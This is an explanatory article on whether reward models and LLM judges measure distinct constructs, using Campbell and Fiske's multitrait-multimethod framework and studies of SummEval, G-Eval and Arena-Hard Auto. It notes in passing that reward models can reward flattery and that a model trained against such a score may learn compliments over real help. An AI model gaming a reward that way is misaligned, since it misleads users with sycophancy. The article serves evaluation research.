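# Testing whether a reward model measures one construct or several entangled ones

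## Reward models, constructs and the two tests of validity

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good the response is. Developers use this number to train language models. The model in training writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also use the scores to pick the best of several drafts. An LLM judge is similar, but it is a general language model prompted to score or compare responses. People tend to read both kinds of score as measures of helpfulness, honesty or overall quality. Psychologists, who have long had to score traits they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence, anxiety and leadership, have developed tests of whether a score measures what it is supposed to measure.

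### From choices to a single score

The raw material of a reward model is a pile of choices. A rater sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. To turn many such choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden strength $r$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

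$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. If A scores 3 points more than B, the chance is 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 2 has no meaning by itself.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard way to build a reward model. Developers take a language model and attach a small linear layer to its internal representation of the last token, so that it outputs one number instead of text. They then adjust the model's weights to minimize $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the recorded pairs. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31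 when it scores one point lower, so training raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this recipe: preferences are transitive, a single scalar determines them, only the difference in reward matters, and pairs are independent, with no rater effects. Real preference data often violate these assumptions. The formula also doesn't specify what the scalar measures. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, the reward represents whatever aspects of a response the raters happened to use on the responses they saw.

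An LLM judge gets its standard from written instructions. The textbook reproduces a well-known judging prompt with instructions to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard length and the order of the responses. A judge needs no preference data of its own, can explain its verdict, and can score each criterion separately if instructed to. But length may still affect its verdict despite the instruction, and asking for six scores does not guarantee six different judgments. Many developers now use LLM judges to produce the preference data on which they train reward models.

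Suppose a user posts a business plan for a café with the wrong rent entered. One response finds the mistake, redoes the budget and opens by calling the plan brilliant. The other is curt and misses the mistake. If a rater picks the first, we can't tell from this choice alone whether the corrected budget or the compliment was the reason, and even a thousand choices of the same kind may not be enough to tell.

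Suppose the reward is $r = a\,h + b\,f$, where $h$ is helpfulness, $f$ is flattery, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. The gap between two responses is then $a\,\Delta h + b\,\Delta f$. If the more helpful response in every training pair is also more flattering by the same amount, the gap reduces to $(a+b)\,\Delta h$. A model that rewards only helpfulness ($a=1$, $b=0$) and one that rewards only flattery ($a=0$, $b=1$) then make identical predictions on every pair, so they have the same loss and the same accuracy on new pairs of the same kind. Their predictions differ only on other kinds of pairs, such as a blunt, useful answer against a charming, useless one. Real data are less extreme, but the more strongly two qualities are correlated, the less we can infer about the weights from the choices.

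A single score would be ambiguous even if we knew the weights. With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, a response with 3 units of help and no flattery scores 3, and so does a response with 2 units of help and 2 of flattery.

A developer may want some of this mixing. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) contrasts reward models with older evaluation metrics, which mostly target one narrow quality such as the accuracy of a translation. A reward model has to score many kinds of tasks, and the preferences it captures include whether the system refused a bad request or avoided toxic language. The survey also reports unwanted mixing, with some reward models and judges favoring confident-sounding answers, longer answers, or style over content.

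### Constructs, reliability and validity

A construct is a quality, such as helpfulness, that people take a score to measure but cannot observe directly. Classical test theory, as *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* describes it, treats the observed score as the sum of a true score and random error. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that is not random error. If true differences among responses contribute a variance of 8 and random error contributes 2, the reliability is 8/10, or .80.

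A measure can easily be reliable while measuring the wrong construct. A program that counts words returns the same count for a given text every time, but calling that count "helpfulness" requires separate evidence that it measures helpfulness.

The standard account of that connection is Campbell and Fiske's (1959) *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, which places reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement when the methods are as different as possible. Measures show convergent validity when they agree in this second way, for example when a questionnaire, an interview and an observer all rank people similarly on anxiety.

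They argued that agreement is only half of the evidence. Anyone who proposes a new construct is distinguishing it from others, and the measurements should support those distinctions. Discriminant validity is evidence that measures of different constructs stay distinguishable from one another, so a test can fail by correlating *too highly* with a test of something else. Their classic example is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, which Robert L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests correlated only .23 to .31 with one another, but .29 to .40 with subtests of general mental alertness that used a different kind of task. The test therefore provided no evidence that social intelligence was a separate construct.

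### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske called every test a "trait-method unit," a combination of content and procedure, both of which produce systematic differences in scores. The differences that come from the procedure are called method variance. To separate method variance from the construct, a researcher needs to measure at least two constructs with at least two methods, using every method on every construct. The resulting correlations form a table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix (MTMM), which has four kinds of cell.

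| Kind of cell | What the two scores share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability diagonal | Same construct, same method | Judge's helpfulness score and a repeat of it |
| Validity diagonal | Same construct, different method | Judge's helpfulness and human-rated helpfulness |
| Heterotrait-monomethod | Different construct, same method | Judge's helpfulness and judge's agreeableness |
| Heterotrait-heteromethod | Different construct, different method | Judge's helpfulness and human-rated agreeableness |

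Campbell and Fiske set four criteria for reading it:

1. *Convergence.* Correlations on the validity diagonal should differ significantly from zero and be large enough to make further study worthwhile.
2. *Construct over nothing in common.* Each of those correlations should exceed the correlations in its row and column between scores that share neither construct nor method.
3. *Construct over method.* A score should correlate more highly with another method's score for the same construct than with the same method's scores for other constructs.
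4. *Stable pattern.* The constructs should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods supply the scores.

Only the convergence criterion concerns convergent validity. The other three supply the discriminant evidence.

Campbell and Fiske remarked that published measures often failed the "construct over nothing in common" test, even though it seems too obvious to state. One of their earliest examples comes from a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, which measured courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive in schoolchildren, once through ratings by classmates and once through a word-association test. The classmates' ratings looked excellent on their own, with reliabilities from .74 to .89. But ratings of *different* traits correlated .63 to .78 with one another, while the two measures of the *same* trait correlated only .10 to .16. The classmates were largely reporting one opinion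 of each child, and that opinion had almost nothing to do with the word-association results.

Comparing correlations within and across methods shows the size of method variance. In the artificial matrix that Campbell and Fiske built to illustrate the technique, traits A and B correlate .51 when one method measures both and .22 when different methods measure them. The traits are the same, so the shared method accounts for the difference, provided the tests are about equally reliable. In ratings, a common form of method variance is halo, in which a rater's general impression influences the separate scores.

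Whether a tendency counts as trait or method depends on what the test is meant to measure. Campbell and Fiske pointed out that a tendency to agree with statements is a nuisance to one tester and the trait of interest to another. Similarly, a language model's agreement with the user contaminates a measure of helpfulness but is the target of a measure of sycophancy.

Method variance also appears in AI evaluation, though so far it has been shown across whole benchmarks rather than single responses. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they predicted the correlation between each pair from whether the two had the same stated concept and whether they had the same scoring format. When they divided the formats into LLM-judged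 and everything else, shared format had a coefficient of .526 and shared concept had −.058. Benchmarks ranked the models similarly because a language model graded them, even when their stated concepts differed. However, the existing benchmarks don't cross every concept with every format, as a proper MTMM would, so some of the format effect could come from other features of judge-graded benchmarks.

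### A worked example

Suppose an LLM judge and a panel of human raters each score the same few hundred responses for helpfulness and agreeableness (how far the response goes along with the user). The numbers here are invented, and reliabilities are in parentheses.

| | Judge: helpful | Judge: agreeable | Humans: helpful | Humans: agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: helpful | (.90) | | | |
| Judge: agreeable | .80 | (.90) | | |
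| Humans: helpful | .55 | .45 | (.70) | |
| Humans: agreeable | .42 | .50 | .35 | (.70) |

The judge's scores correlate reasonably well with human ratings of the same construct, at .55 for helpfulness and .50 for agreeableness. Both correlations are slightly higher than the .45 and .42 found when both construct and method differ. If we tested only convergence, we would conclude that the judge is valid.

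The judge's scores fail one criterion, construct over method. Its helpfulness score correlates more strongly with its own agreeableness score (.80) than with human helpfulness ratings (.55). Its agreeableness score fails in the same way, correlating only .50 with human agreeableness ratings. The human scores pass because the two human ratings correlate only .35 with each other. The pattern of relations among constructs can't be checked here, because two constructs have only one relation between them and the check needs at least three constructs.

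The judge's two scores most likely share a large component that the human scores lack. That component might be a general impression of the response. The judge might also treat going along with the user as part of being helpful, in which case its concept of helpfulness would differ from the human raters'. The matrix cannot separate these explanations. Someone who had only the judge's scores could easily conclude from their correlation of .80 that helpful answers tend to be agreeable. Campbell and Fiske described a similar case. In interviews, people's attitudes to their fathers and to their bosses correlated .64, which could be taken as evidence of a general attitude to authority. When an interview measured one attitude and a checklist measured the other, the correlations were only .19 and .08.

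The two scores correlate at .80, so they share 64% of their variance. This is a practical concern for anyone using such a judge in training, because selecting responses for high helpfulness often also selects for high agreeableness.

### Correcting for unreliability

Random error pulls correlations toward zero. That makes convergent validity look worse than it is and discriminant validity look better, since two measures of the same thing can appear distinct merely because both are noisy. The usual remedy is a formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904, which estimates the correlation that error-free scores would have:

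$$r' = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

Here $r_{xy}$ is the observed correlation, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the two reliabilities. With an observed correlation of .60 and reliabilities of .80 and .75, the denominator is $\sqrt{.60} \approx .775$, and the corrected correlation is about .77.

In the invented example, the correction raises agreement on helpfulness from .55 to .69 and on agreeableness from .50 to .63. It also raises the correlation between the judge's two scores from .80 to .89. That correlation is higher than either agreement figure, so the example still fails the construct-over-method test, and noisy human ratings do not explain the failure. The .89 may be inaccurate, however, because the formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. Campbell and Fiske warned that errors within one method tend to be correlated. If the judge gives both scores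 in a single pass, a misreading of the response will affect both.

The correction also becomes unstable when reliability is low. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, simulated laboratory tasks with realistic amounts of noise and a true correlation of .80. The corrected estimates ranged from .38 to 1.72, and about one in ten exceeded 1, the maximum for a correlation. The correction is a modest adjustment when reliabilities are .80, but its result is close to a guess when they are .30.

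The source of the reliability estimates also matters. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had a language model mark short science answers against checklists for which the correct verdicts were known. KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient that measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers, was .522 for the judge's verdicts and .523 for the correct ones. The coefficient mostly reflected how much the answers differed from one another. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, changing only the spread of the answers moved the coefficient from .01 to .68. Repeating the judgment does not solve the problem, because agreement between repeated runs of one prompt reflects only the randomness of text generation. Zhu recommends varying the wording of the judge's instructions or checking its verdicts against known answers.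 The problem with repetition is extreme for reward models. A fixed network gives the same text the same score every time, so scoring it again would suggest a reliability of 1.

### Common causes and composites

Factor analysis, which also goes back to Spearman's 1904 work, explains many correlations with a few hidden variables. It models each observed score $y_i$ as $y_i = \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i$, where $\eta$ is the hidden factor, the loading $\lambda_i$ is the strength of its effect on that score, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever remains. If two standardized scores load .8 and .7 on one factor and have nothing else in common, they should correlate $.8 \times .7 = .56$. An analyst looks for loadings that reproduce the whole table of correlations, and adds factors when one is not enough. The analyst must then name the factors, and this is the step where analysts go wrong. Campbell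 and Fiske discussed a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge, given in verbal and pictorial form. One estimate attributed 61% of the systematic variance to a general factor and under 12% to the difference between mechanical and electrical content. That general factor could equally be broad technical skill or ease with multiple-choice questions, and analysts cannot tell which until someone adds a method that differs more from these two.

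People who build reward models may object that a reward model need not measure a single trait. Its purpose is to predict which response people will choose. People choose for several reasons at once, so a model that combines those reasons the way people do works as intended. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly holds that developers should evaluate a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behavior it leads to, and should not read its raw score as an absolute utility.

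The objection is right that not every useful score has a single trait behind it. Psychometricians distinguish common-cause models from composites. In a common-cause model, the construct produces its indicators. In an example from *Studying Socioeconomic Status*, being satisfied with life leads a person to agree that "the conditions of my life are excellent," and the items on such a questionnaire correlate because they share that cause. A composite is instead determined by its ingredients. It is a weighted sum, $C = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$, and the ingredients need not correlate. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which combines five separate signs of a newborn's condition. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, add an intermediate case, in which observed events such as divorce or a job change cause a hidden variable like exposure to stress without fully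 determining it. They also note that factor analysis, and most social-science work on reliability and validity, tacitly assume the common-cause model.

Removing one item from a common-cause scale lowers its reliability somewhat but leaves the construct largely unchanged, whereas removing an ingredient from a composite changes the construct itself. Weak correlations among the parts are a serious problem for a common-cause scale but harmless for a composite. Kruasom (2026) stresses in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* that good statistical fit does not show which kind a researcher has. An omitted dimension or a shared method can produce much the same correlations as a real common cause, so the researcher has to settle the question with an argument about what the score means.

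A general reward score looks much more like a composite. Accuracy, completeness, tone and caution all go into it, and there is no reason to expect them to rise and fall together, so it is no criticism to find that the score has several ingredients. But a composite is defined by its ingredients and their weights, and Kruasom points out that changing the weights changes what the composite means. Nobody specifies these weights for a reward model. Training infers them from choices, and where flattery and help occur together in the data, the choices don't determine how much weight each gets. Held-out accuracy cannot reveal the split if the held-out pairs have the same overlap. The split starts to matter when a language model is trained against the score, because compliments are easier to produce than corrected budgets.

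So the objection holds for a score labeled "predicted preference." Anyone who calls the same score "helpfulness" is claiming that it tracks that quality and not related ones, and that claim needs discriminant evidence. The objection is weaker for an LLM judge that reports separate scores for helpfulness and honesty, because separate scores imply that the two qualities can be told apart.

Discriminant validity, in Campbell and Fiske's sense, concerns the overlap between measures of *different* constructs. The term is often used for another check, in which a researcher collects responses known to be good and responses known to be bad and shows that the score separates them. This check is useful, and a score that fails it has a serious problem. But if the good responses are also longer and warmer than the bad ones, a word counter or a warmth detector could separate the groups just as well. To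 show discriminant validity, the researcher would also have to measure length and warmth and show that the helpfulness score doesn't simply track them.

Even then, the result holds only for the rival constructs the researcher included. Campbell and Fiske compared the task to proving that some object does not exist. If a measure of A overlaps little with measures of B and C, that does not reliably show that it is distinct from D. In their example, social poise is probably easy to distinguish from an interest in art but must still be distinguished from leadership. Similarly, a helpfulness score is easier to distinguish from toxicity than from agreement with the user.

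## Four qualities of a summary, scored by experts and by a language model

News summaries provided an early test of whether an LLM judge can keep several qualities apart. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, proposed a framework called MetricEval, which applies the reliability and validity tests of educational testing to automatic evaluators. They tried it on SummEval, a public collection of 1,700 summaries. Seventeen summarization systems had each summarized the same 100 news articles, and three experts had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The paper that introduced the data, *SummEval* (2020), defines the qualities roughly as follows:

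- *Coherence*: the sentences build into a well-organized whole.
- *Consistency*: the source article supports every statement.
- *Fluency*: the individual sentences have no grammatical or formatting errors.
- *Relevance*: the summary includes the important content and leaves out the rest.

The four qualities are different in principle. A summary can be fluent but false, or it can pick the right facts and put them in a confusing order.

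### The experts' matrix

Xiao and colleagues treated each expert as a separate method. Here is the part of their matrix for coherence and relevance, with reliabilities in parentheses:

| | Coh. 1 | Coh. 2 | Coh. 3 | Rel. 1 | Rel. 2 | Rel. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, expert 1 | (.96) | | | | | |
| Coherence, expert 2 | .79 | (.98) | | | | |
| Coherence, expert 3 | .69 | .81 | (.95) | | | |
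| Relevance, expert 1 | .71 | .74 | .60 | (.92) | | |
| Relevance, expert 2 | .56 | .65 | .60 | .79 | (.98) | |
| Relevance, expert 3 | .72 | .66 | .65 | .78 | .72 | (.91) |

The convergent evidence is good. The experts' coherence scores correlate .69 to .81 with one another, and their relevance scores .72 to .79.

The discriminant evidence is weaker. Expert 1's coherence score correlates .69 with expert 3's coherence score but .71 with expert 1's own relevance score, so it fails the construct-over-method test. It also correlates .72 with expert 3's relevance score, even though both the quality and the expert differ. The other comparisons between coherence and relevance come out in the right order, some narrowly. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been rating one underlying characteristic under two names.

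Fluency does worse in the full matrix, though Xiao and colleagues discuss it less. Expert 1's fluency scores correlate more strongly with the other two experts' relevance scores (.74 and .72) than with their fluency scores (.53 and .63). One likely reason is that fluency ratings hardly varied. According to *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), 88% of the human fluency ratings and 89% of the consistency ratings were 5 out of 5, so a few flawed summaries determine how the systems rank on these qualities.

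The three experts were also less independent than separate methods should be. Their agreement was .41 after the first round. In a second round, they revisited large disagreements and could see one another's scores, and agreement rose to .71. The second round probably raised the convergent correlations.

### What 17 systems can support

The correlations in the matrix are between rankings of systems, not between scores of individual summaries. Xiao and colleagues define their reliability coefficients across systems, and the values in the table above are consistent with this. They used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Seventeen systems form 136 pairs, so without ties τ changes in steps of 2/136, or about .015, and every correlation in the table is a multiple of that step, after rounding.

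Some of the differences are small. A τ of .69 means that two experts ordered 115 pairs of systems the same way and 21 the opposite way. For .72, the counts are 117 and 19. Expert 1's coherence score therefore fails the comparison with expert 3's relevance score by two pairs of systems.

*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) measured how much such rankings depend on the choice of articles. Rankings of the systems by human ratings on two random draws of articles correlated at most about .80 to .85. By that standard, the experts agreed about as well as anyone could expect. But the correlation between human ratings and ROUGE-2, an older metric that counts word pairs shared with a reference summary, had a 95% interval of −.09 to .84.

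Comparing two correlations is even harder. The same group's earlier *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) deliberately damaged a ROUGE metric by computing it on a random portion of each summary's words. Williams' test, a common way to compare two correlations, essentially never detected the damage in SummEval's system rankings.

Seventeen systems are enough to show that experts broadly agree, but too few to rank correlations that are close together. A correlation across systems also reflects real differences in the systems' ability. Improve-abs, for example, had the lowest average score on all four qualities, and a system like that raises every correlation, even when the experts separate their criteria carefully.

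### Why four factors can fit when two nearly coincide

Xiao and colleagues also ran a confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies in advance which scores depend on which hidden factors. This analysis used the individual 1-to-5 ratings rather than 17 averages. They assumed one factor for each of the four qualities and let each expert's rating depend only on the factor for the quality being rated. The fit was excellent, with a comparative fit index of .999, where 1 is perfect, and a root mean square error of approximation of .047, below the usual cutoff of .05. But the coherence and relevance factors correlated at .86, so they shared about 74% of their variance.

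These results are compatible because fit indices measure how well a model reproduces the observed correlations. They don't measure how far apart the factors are. In this model, the predicted correlation between a coherence rating and a relevance rating is

$$\lambda_{\text{coh}} \times \phi \times \lambda_{\text{rel}},$$

where the two $\lambda$s are loadings and $\phi$ is the correlation between the factors. For expert 1 the loadings are .90 and .79, so the prediction is $.90 \times .86 \times .79 \approx .61$. The fitting procedure is free to choose $\phi$. If the data require a value near 1, it picks one, and the fit remains good. To find out whether the data need two factors, a researcher would fix $\phi$ at 1, refit the model and see how much worse it gets. With 1,700 summaries even a correlation of .95 might differ detectably from 1, so the researcher would still have to decide whether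 the remaining difference matters for any practical use.

The model also has no factors for individual experts. If an expert's general opinion of a summary affected all four of their ratings, the model would either estimate higher correlations between the qualities or fit worse. Some of the .86 may therefore come from the raters rather than the summaries.

### G-Eval's scores

The second matrix in the paper adds an LLM judge called G-Eval, which prompts a model with evaluation steps for a named quality. Xiao and colleagues compared its scores with a combined score from the three experts. These are the correlations for the GPT-4 version, again across 17 systems:

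| G-Eval score for | Expert coherence | Expert consistency | Expert fluency | Expert relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | .65 | .62 | .75 | .75 |
| Consistency | .46 | .72 | .47 | .65 |
| Fluency | .65 | .50 | .60 | .72 |
| Relevance | .60 | .63 | .71 | .76 |

If the judge separated the qualities as the experts did, the highest number in each row would be on the diagonal. This is true for consistency and relevance. But the judge's coherence score agrees better with the experts' fluency and relevance scores than with their coherence score, and its fluency score agrees best with their relevance score.

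The gap between .65 and .75 amounts to only seven pairs of systems, so that comparison alone is weak evidence. The correlations among G-Eval's scores add to that evidence. Its coherence and relevance scores correlate .90, against .69 for the experts, and the average across all six pairs of qualities is .71, against .52. Correlated scores are not proof that G-Eval confuses the qualities, since good summaries tend to be good in several ways, but its scores are more correlated than the experts' scores for the same systems.

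Unreliability doesn't explain the overlap, because the four GPT-4 scores have reliabilities of .96 to .98. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) also found consistently high reliability for LLM judges on the SummEval criteria.

### Edits aimed at one quality

Editing the text avoids the problem that good qualities occur together. If an edit damages only a summary's spelling, its spelling-related scores should fall and the others should stay the same. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) built such a test in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* They defined 11 criteria from about 300 papers and arranged them in a hierarchy, so that a grammar error, for example, should also lower fluency and readability. They then designed 18 kinds of edit, each aimed at one quality, and applied all of them to 1,000 texts: news and dialogue summaries,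 paraphrases, and descriptions of data tables. Simple rules produced four kinds of edit, such as swapping sentences, and GPT-4 wrote the other 14.

Forty annotators judged on a sample which criteria each edit should affect. With detailed definitions, their judgments matched the design 94.4% of the time. GPT-3.5 then scored the original and edited texts on each criterion separately, on a five-point scale. The originals scored close to 5. The table gives the average drop after four of the edits:

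| Edit (and its target) | Coherence | Grammar | Informativeness | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap sentences (coherence) | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Misspell words (grammar) | 1.16 | 3.65 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Delete a sentence (informativeness) | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Contradict the source (non-contradiction) | 2.91 | 2.78 | 2.52 | 3.68 |

Spelling mistakes lowered the coherence score almost eight times as much as putting the sentences in the wrong order. Contradicting the source lowered the grammar score by 2.78 points, although the edited sentences were still grammatical. The scores did partly separate the criteria, since the spelling and contradiction edits each had their largest effect on the score they were meant to lower. But a low coherence score from this judge is more likely to indicate a factual or spelling error than a lack of coherence.

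GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should fall, but worse at keeping the other scores unchanged. A more capable judge may therefore notice more errors and count them against more criteria. The scores also converged when Hu and colleagues left the criterion blank, which suggests that the judge applies a default standard of quality regardless of its instructions. Telling the judge to consider only the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. Asking it to list the relevant errors first, or to check its own verdict, didn't reliably fix the problem either.

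The design's main weakness is that GPT-4 wrote most of the edits and the annotators checked only a sample. If an edit accidentally damaged two qualities, the judge would seem to confuse them even if it scored both correctly. Such edits could explain small effects, but they are unlikely to explain a drop of 2.78 points in grammar.

### Newer judges

The problem persists in newer models. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 mini, on SummEval and three other datasets. Their measure, CorrGap, uses the human ratings to find texts with uneven profiles, such as a fluent summary with factual errors. For each quality, they first group texts with the same human score. Within each group, they separate the half whose other qualities differ most from the target quality from the half whose qualities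 are more alike. They then compute the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores in each half:

$$\text{CorrGap} = \left|\,\text{corr}_{\text{similar}} - \text{corr}_{\text{uneven}}\,\right|.$$

A judge that considers only the target quality should do equally well on both halves. One that also responds to the other qualities will do worse on the uneven half.

GPT-5.4 mini had the best overall results, but its average gap on SummEval was .20, with statistically significant gaps for all four qualities. Llama 3.3 70B, judging in the same format, had an average gap of .30. Larger models agreed more with humans but didn't consistently have smaller gaps. The gaps were smaller elsewhere. On Topical-Chat, a set of conversations, GPT-5.4 mini's average gap was .09, and the gap was significant for only one of four qualities.

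The human raters could also have misjudged the texts with uneven profiles, which would produce a gap even if the judge scored them correctly. Li and Chaturvedi checked for this and found similar agreement among raters in both halves. That check is less reassuring for SummEval because its experts had seen one another's scores.

They also tried telling the judge to ignore the other qualities. On SummEval the gap became slightly larger for all three models they tested, though it shrank in some other settings. Scoring each quality in a separate request isn't enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) adopts this practice partly because of Hu and colleagues' results, but the judges in both studies still confused qualities when they scored one at a time. Li and Chaturvedi had more success with a second step that deletes irrelevant evidence from the judge's written reasoning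 before it scores again. For the three models, this reduced the average gap by about .02. Narrowing the task helped more. FactScore, which splits a summary into small claims and checks each against the source, had a gap of .05 to .06 for consistency, compared with .12 to .22 for the general-purpose judge.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested the effect of the criterion directly by reversing its meaning in 1,000 medical conversations from the benchmark HealthBench and leaving the responses unchanged. A judge that followed the criterion would have reversed its verdict every time, but the actual judge did so in 16.8% of cases for responses from Gemma and 32.2% for responses from LLaMA. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty because a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them, although the researchers checked a selection by hand.

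### Fluent or merely probable

If one general standard affects every score, it may not be quality at all. A judge might simply prefer fluent text, or text that it finds easy to predict. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to each successive token. A perplexity of 2 means that the model gave the actual tokens a typical probability of one half. *Play Favorites* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Stureborg and colleagues in which LLM judges tended to give higher scores to text with lower perplexity.

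*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. Four families of open models judged one another's responses in 9,312 comparisons, and judges favored responses from their own family by about 7 percentage points. Those responses were also more predictable to the judges, with a perplexity of about 2 instead of 4. Adding predictability to the statistical model reduced the coefficient for same-family preference by 61%, from .299 to .116, and predictability itself strongly predicted the verdict.

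That pattern is consistent with a judge that rewards familiar text, but it would also appear if better responses were easier to predict. Awuni and colleagues therefore describe the 61% as descriptive rather than as a causal share. They recommend an experiment that varies predictability while holding quality fixed.

Other results suggest that perplexity is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found correlations of about −.3 to −.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity, which corresponds to 9% to 16% of the variance. The judge still favored English answers over Chinese ones when the difference in perplexity was the same. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs with similarly low perplexity, using a ratio that exceeds 1 when judges favor their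 own work. The ratio was still 1.48 on programming tasks, but a negligible 1.03 on medical ones.

Hu and colleagues found that replacing ordinary words with uncommon phrases lowered GPT-3.5's overall score by only 0.10 points, while contradicting the source in fluent sentences lowered it by 3.09, so fluency alone can't explain its scores. Probability is harder to rule out as an explanation, because a model with the source in its context also assigns a low probability to a contradiction.

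## Rubric criteria that move together: shared impression or real correlation?

G-Eval's scores for different qualities may have overlapped because good summaries tend to be good in several ways, or because the judge model gave essentially the same overall rating under every heading. Two later studies, of chatbot answers and school essays, show how hard it is to tell these explanations apart.

### Five criteria on Arena-Hard Auto

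Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, examined Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from chatbot users. It ranks models by having an LLM judge compare their answer to each question with a fixed baseline model's answer. The researchers had four judges compare the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. Each judge produced all six scores in one pass, using a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better."

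The instructions told the judge not to mix the criteria, but the definitions overlapped. Correctness included following any instructions about style and formatting. The descriptions of correctness and conciseness both stated that short answers typically score higher, so even a judge that followed the instructions perfectly would give correlated scores for those two criteria.

In one setting, most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above .93, averaged over the four judges. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse, meaning that the five criteria behave almost like one. Their factor analysis supported this, with many criteria loading heavily on factors other than their own.

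They also measured how well the five criterion scores $f_1,\dots,f_5$ predict the overall verdict $o$, using the regression

$$o = \beta_0 + \beta_1 f_1 + \dots + \beta_5 f_5 + \varepsilon.$$

$R^2$ is the share of the variance in verdicts that this equation explains. A second version adds the squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combines them in a more complicated way. The unexplained share is one minus the larger $R^2$.

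| Judge | $R^2$, scores only | $R^2$, with squares and products | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | .70 | .74 | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | .52 | .55 | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | .46 | .48 | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | .37–.38 | .39–.40 | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | .26 | .29 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | .07–.10 | .10–.13 | 87–91% |

These results seem to conflict with the factor collapse. If one general impression determined every score, it would also determine the overall verdict, and the criterion scores would predict that verdict very well. GPT-4o-mini comes closest to this pattern. DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts are only weakly related to its criterion scores, which is a different failure from halo.

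### Single comparisons and model averages

The explanation is probably that the two statistics describe different levels of data. The $R^2$ values describe single comparisons, in which one judge compares two answers to one question. Feuer and colleagues don't state the level of the .93 correlations outright, but these most likely describe how whole models rank on each criterion after averaging over many questions. Averaging removes most of the noise in single comparisons, so scores on different criteria can correlate strongly across models even if they barely correlate across individual answers.

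Suppose each of a judge's six scores is the sum of the model's real strength, with a variance of .1, and random noise, with a variance of .9. The noise in each score is independent of the noise in the others, so this judge has no halo at all. In single comparisons, any two criteria correlate only .10, and the five criteria together explain

$$R^2 = \frac{5 \times .10^2}{1 + 4 \times .10} \approx .036$$

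of the variance in the verdict. Over 500 questions, the noise in each average shrinks to $.9/500 = .0018$, and the averages for any two criteria correlate at

$$\frac{.1}{.1 + .0018} \approx .98.$$

So a judge with no halo effect could produce criterion scores that are nearly interchangeable at the model level, even if 96% of the variance in its verdicts is unexplained.

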